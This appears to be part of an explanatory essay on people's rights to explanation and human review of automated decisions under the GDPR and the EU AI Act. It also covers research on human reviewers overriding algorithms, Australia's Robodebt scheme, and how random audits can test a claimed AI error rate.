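People in the European Union have some legal rights to a human reviewer and an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that an organisation may still make such decisions with the person's express consent, when a contract makes them necessary, or when EU or national law authorises them.

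If the exception is consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain its own safeguards. A tax office would normally rely on such a law, so the neighbour's right to a human reviewer would depend on what his parliament had written into it.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every automated recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

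Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in November 2025, and *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, says one of them would weaken the article. EDRi reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped this proposal. National governments agreed on a common position on the wider package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but any amendment still needs the European Parliament's agreement to become law.

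In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU explained what people are entitled to know about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such a firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much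 the person may see.

For Dana's neighbour, a useful explanation would be that the AI counted £9,000 from a company he has never worked for, and that without that money he would owe nothing. He could then see the mistake and prove it. He would learn neither fact from the program's code.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can demand an explanation of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only to "high-risk" systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems that decide who gets public benefits but not ordinary tax assessment.

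It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. But a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the duties of the organisations that make and use them. For systems on the Annex III list, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027.

But the same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also limits the Act's application to older systems. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the postponed date, the Act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Every high-risk system in use today falls under this limit. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their systems into line. Read literally, Article 86 now applies but entitles almost nobody to an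 explanation. A court might read the amendment more generously, but someone refused a benefit today would be safer relying on the GDPR.

| Law | What it gives people | Does it concern the procedure or the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions, and in some cases a human reviewer | Both: it restricts which procedures organisations may use and lets people contest single verdicts |
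| Case C-203/22 | An explanation of how an organisation used someone's data | Mainly the verdict, though the explanation has to describe the procedure behind it |
| AI Act Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision | Both, but it gives no right to change either |

### Who is owed an explanation

These laws give explanations to the person whom a decision affects. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues for a broader duty in "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation". In outline, the argument is:

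1. Using computer systems to exercise power over people is permissible, in general, only if those who do so have proper authority and follow legitimate procedures.
2. Reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to find out whether this is so.
3. They can find out only if those in power can explain how they make decisions, including how they use the computer systems.
4. So those in power owe the community such an explanation.

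Lazar's duty therefore mainly concerns the procedure. The neighbour could learn from his explanation that the AI had counted the wrong income, but it wouldn't show whether the AI had made the same mistake with 10,000 other households. Dana has reason to care about that even if her own bill is right, because the tax office acts in her name too.

The public needs more than evidence that the system is accurate, although a critic might say that this is enough. Such evidence would show that the system has epistemic value, but not that the tax office had legal power to use it or that it was applying the rules parliament had passed. For example, a system could predict very accurately who had underpaid tax by using people's ethnicity, and citizens would need to know this before deciding whether to accept it.

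Explaining every result may not be feasible. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests substitutes, such as published principles stating what a system is meant to do and what it will not do, short letters giving reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and a predictable way to get a decision reviewed. Published principles help the public judge the procedure, but someone trying to find a wrong figure in their bill needs a letter explaining the result.

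He also needs to know whom to complain to. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from identifying who is responsible for it. A tax office could explain its decision clearly but blame its supplier for the error, and the supplier could reply that it only followed the office's instructions.

### Whether human reviewers make results more accurate

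A right to a human reviewer is meant to protect people from a computer's mistakes, but the reviewer makes mistakes too. When she reverses a yes-or-no decision, either she or the system is right, so her reversals reduce accuracy if she is wrong in more than half of them. This can happen even if she is right about most cases overall.

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong. A human reviewer judges claims correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the AI got them right. The table compares what happens if she reviews no claims, all of them, or only the 600 that are appealed, half of which the AI got wrong.

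| Claims reviewed | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions reversed | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| All 10,000 | 400 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| 600 appeals | 240 | 60 | 320 |

The same reviewer cuts the number of errors by more than a third when hearing appeals but quadruples it in the other arrangement. Appeals work better because people who know their own circumstances pick out cases that are more likely to be wrong. With this reviewer, appeals improve accuracy as long as more than 20 per cent of appealed decisions are mistaken. The weakness of appeals is that hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour.

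Many studies have found that people who can override an algorithm often make its results worse. In a 2023 working paper, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges in an American city who saw an algorithm's recommendations but could override them. They compared the defendants each judge released with those the algorithm would have released. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better.

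A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than people and to improve it when people were better than the AI. As AI improves, a human reviewer who sees the same information as the AI may therefore become less useful.

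Reviewers may also fail to intervene when they should. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. This is a particular problem for laws that treat human involvement as a safeguard, because the participants mostly followed the AI even though they were free to ignore it.

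Some evidence favours human judgment. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, varied whether a judge saw a risk score and its recommendation before deciding on bail. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2025 that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that following them automatically would generally have led to worse decisions. The risk score was a simple formula, so the result may not hold for a more capable AI.

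Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made the software show staff some incorrect risk scores. They found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. Staff could look at other information about the family, which may be how they noticed something was wrong.

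In most of these experiments, the human and the AI judged the same case on much the same evidence. But in an appeal, the neighbour can bring bank statements that the AI never saw, and a reviewer who reads them can correct the AI's mistake without being a better judge than the AI. The studies are therefore a good reason not to let officials change results at will, but a much weaker reason to abolish appeals. Job applicants also valued an appeal about equally whatever the system's error rate, so appeals may matter for reasons other than accuracy.

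### Robodebt

Appeals can correct one result after another without anyone correcting the procedure. This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme used simple arithmetic instead of machine learning, but it automated decisions that officials had previously made after investigating.

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the department divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned this average every fortnight.

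Suppose a woman has no work for half the year and claims benefits, then finds a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight. Over the year she earns A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The department would conclude that she earned A$1,000 in each of the fortnights when she truthfully reported earning nothing, and would ask for some of her benefits back. The method works for people with steady incomes, but many people claim benefits because their incomes aren't steady.

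Officials had often checked such discrepancies with employers. Under the new scheme, recipients largely had to show that they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law.

The public first noticed the problem through individual debts. As the number of letters rose sharply in late 2016, recipients began comparing their experiences online, and volunteers set up a website called #NotMyDebt to collect their stories. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, decided that an average was not enough to prove a debt, and he reached the same conclusion in other cases. The department neither challenged these decisions in court nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so most other recipients never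 learned of them.

The department also avoided a court ruling by giving way in individual cases. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, it wiped her debt before a judge could consider the method. The department had also taken Deanna Amato's tax refund to pay an alleged debt. It then recalculated and found that she owed almost nothing, but her lawyers continued her case. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the Federal Court declared that the demand was not valid.

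The department stopped raising debts from averages alone that month. In May 2020 the government promised to refund about A$721 million for 470,000 debts. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission's witnesses included mothers whose sons had killed themselves after being pursued by the department for debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

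Robodebt was an unacceptable procedure, not an acceptable one with an unusually high error rate, because the department had no legal power to establish debts by averaging. Its demands resembled the tax decreed by Estlund's general, which has no proper procedural source. Some people did owe the amount that the department claimed, but the averaging gave them no duty to pay it. The scheme also shows why a right to appeal isn't enough, since every recipient who won an appeal got the right verdict, but the department went on sending the same letters to everyone else.

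### When errors discredit a procedure

A single wrong bill is weak evidence about how often an AI makes mistakes. If the tax office has announced that 5 per cent of its AI's bills are wrong, people should already expect 500 wrong bills in every 10,000. A neighbour who receives one of them should appeal, but he has learned almost nothing about whether the 5 per cent figure is true.

A random audit can test the figure. Suppose it covers 100 bills. If 5 per cent of all bills are wrong, the auditors should find about five errors. They would find at least eight about 13 per cent of the time by chance, so eight errors would be a reason to check more bills but not to abandon the AI. Now suppose they find 15. If each bill has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability of finding at least 15 errors is

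P(X ≥ 15) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100−k), summed from k = 15 to 100, ≈ 0.00014.

That is about one chance in 7,400. The true rate is probably somewhere between 9 and 23 per cent.

The probability that the tax office was telling the truth isn't 0.00014, because it also depends on how much reason people had to trust the office beforehand. Suppose Dana was 99 per cent sure of the office's figure, and thought that if it was wrong the true rate was 15 per cent. Exactly 15 errors are about 1,100 times as likely at a rate of 15 per cent as at 5 per cent, so she should now be about 92 per cent sure that the rate is 15 per cent. Even someone who started out very confident in the AI should lose most of that confidence.

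The auditors must choose the bills at random. If they looked at 100 bills that people had appealed against, 15 errors would be surprisingly few. A newspaper that asked its readers for examples could fill a page with wrong bills even if the AI got only 5 per cent wrong, because that would be 50,000 bills in a million. Complaints are useful for deciding where to look, as they were in Australia, but they can't establish an error rate.

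An audit can also reveal that an AI with a good average record has a bad record on one group, like the legislature's record on language rights. Suppose the auditors find five errors, as the office predicted, but all five concern casual workers, who received only ten of the 100 bills. If errors fell on households at random, the chance of this would be about one in 300,000. But auditors who look for enough patterns will eventually find one by chance, so they should check a new sample of casual workers before concluding that the AI is unreliable about them.

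A single error can show that a procedure is faulty if people can find out what caused it. A Robodebt recipient who learned that the department had divided her annual income by 26 could see, without a random sample, that the same calculation would go wrong for anyone with irregular earnings. This is a further reason to explain individual results. If the neighbour knows only that his own bill is wrong, an explanation may help him discover a fault in every bill of the same kind.

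Still, a high error rate doesn't always justify going back to the old system. If human assessors get 20 per cent of bills wrong, an AI that gets 15 per cent wrong is better. Citizens would have good reason to stop trusting the office that promised an error rate of 5 per cent. They might demand new managers or outside auditors while continuing to accept the AI. Estlund's standard also compares a procedure with its rivals. Audits matter more to that comparison than any individual's decision to withdraw, because they give everyone the same evidence.

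Caputo proposes building such checks into American administrative law. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, how they tested and monitored it, and which version they used. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards, and an important enough change to a model would require a new legal process. One evaluation could support many decisions, so checking wouldn't have to become more expensive with each new case. But a good audit can't show whether the neighbour's bill is right, so he would still need an appeal.

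Citizens who withdraw their acceptance also have to decide what to do about earlier results. If the AI was accurate until a faulty update in March, the bills from January can stand, and the office should reassess those it sent after the update. If the method was never lawful, as in Robodebt, none of its results were valid. The office should then refund what it collected and recalculate what each person owes, without waiting for people to appeal.
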